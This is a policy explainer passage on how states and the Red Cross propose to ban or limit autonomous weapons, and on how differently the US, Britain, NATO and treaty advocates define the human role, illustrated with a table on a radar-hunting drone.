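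China told the experts in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that operate without human intervention throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. An army would have little reason to want such a weapon. The ban would permit human-commanded and rule-constrained weapons, and most independently acting ones too, because any weapon with a stop button would fall outside it.

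The Red Cross would ban much more. Since 2021 it has recommended prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would also prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people, and restrict the rest. The first ban would probably cover most weapons that act independently, at least with present methods of explaining neural networks. The second would cover a robot that shoots at armed men, however good its rules were. Phalanx could stay in use, because it attacks missiles and its crew supervises it.

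The first ban, on unpredictable weapons, needs a clearer boundary. A weapon that follows simple rules may still use a trained network to recognise tanks, and such networks can fail in surprising ways. The ban would cover a large share of modern designs if every such network made a weapon unpredictable, and hardly any if none did. Negotiators could ask for a tested error rate in the surroundings where the army will use the weapon, but they would then have to agree on the rate and on who does the testing.

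States that want a treaty could leave the Geneva talks and negotiate one among themselves, as states did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. A ban on autonomous weapons without them would still make other countries reluctant to buy or host such weapons, but would not bind several of the armies most likely to build them. The Geneva talks include those armies, which is the main argument for staying and also the reason the talks move so slowly.

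### What makes human control meaningful?

Many treaty proposals rely on the phrase "meaningful human control", which the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude an operator who presses a button without understanding what will happen. On most accounts, the operator needs a weapon that behaves predictably, enough information about the target and its surroundings, and enough time to think about them. Somebody must also be able to intervene and be accountable for the result.

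The United States prefers the term "judgment" to "control". Control suggests that a person guides the weapon until it hits, which would rule out missiles that armies have used for decades. A commander who switches a ship's gun to automatic exercises judgment but has very little control after that. The American wording suits such defences, but it also covers much riskier weapons, since it does not require anybody to watch them after launch.

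Even close allies describe the human role in military AI differently. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, compares the British and NATO wording with the American. Britain's military rules on AI require "appropriate human oversight", while a related policy document refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and care and for clear human responsibility.

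The example of a drone that hunts radars for four hours shows how much each phrase leaves to the reader.

| Wording | A loose reading | A strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate human judgement (United States) | A commander studies the area before launch | An operator checks what surrounds each radar |
| Appropriate human oversight (Britain) | An officer receives the drone's reports | An officer can stop every attack |
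| Clear human responsibility (NATO) | A named commander signs for the launch | The commander can also foresee what the drone will hit |
| Meaningful human control (many treaty proposals) | A person sets the target type, area and time | A person approves each attack with time to refuse |

Under the loose readings, every policy permits the drone to attack a radar on a hospital roof that nobody knew about, although the law of war may not. Under the strict readings, the drone would need a working link and an operator, which would make it a human-commanded weapon. Ukraine's promise that a human makes the final decision is ambiguous in the same way.

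Some of this vagueness is deliberate. States can more easily agree on a phrase that each can interpret in its own way, and they are unlikely to accept a definition that would ban weapons they already own. Armies also need different kinds of control over a gun that has five seconds to fire and a drone that has four hours.

The experts in Geneva could avoid part of the quarrel by negotiating limits on target types, area and time that are stricter for towns than for the open sea. An army could check afterwards whether a drone had stayed inside an area of 10 by 10 kilometres, though outsiders could do so only if the army released its records. Establishing whether the commander's judgement had been "appropriate" would be much harder.
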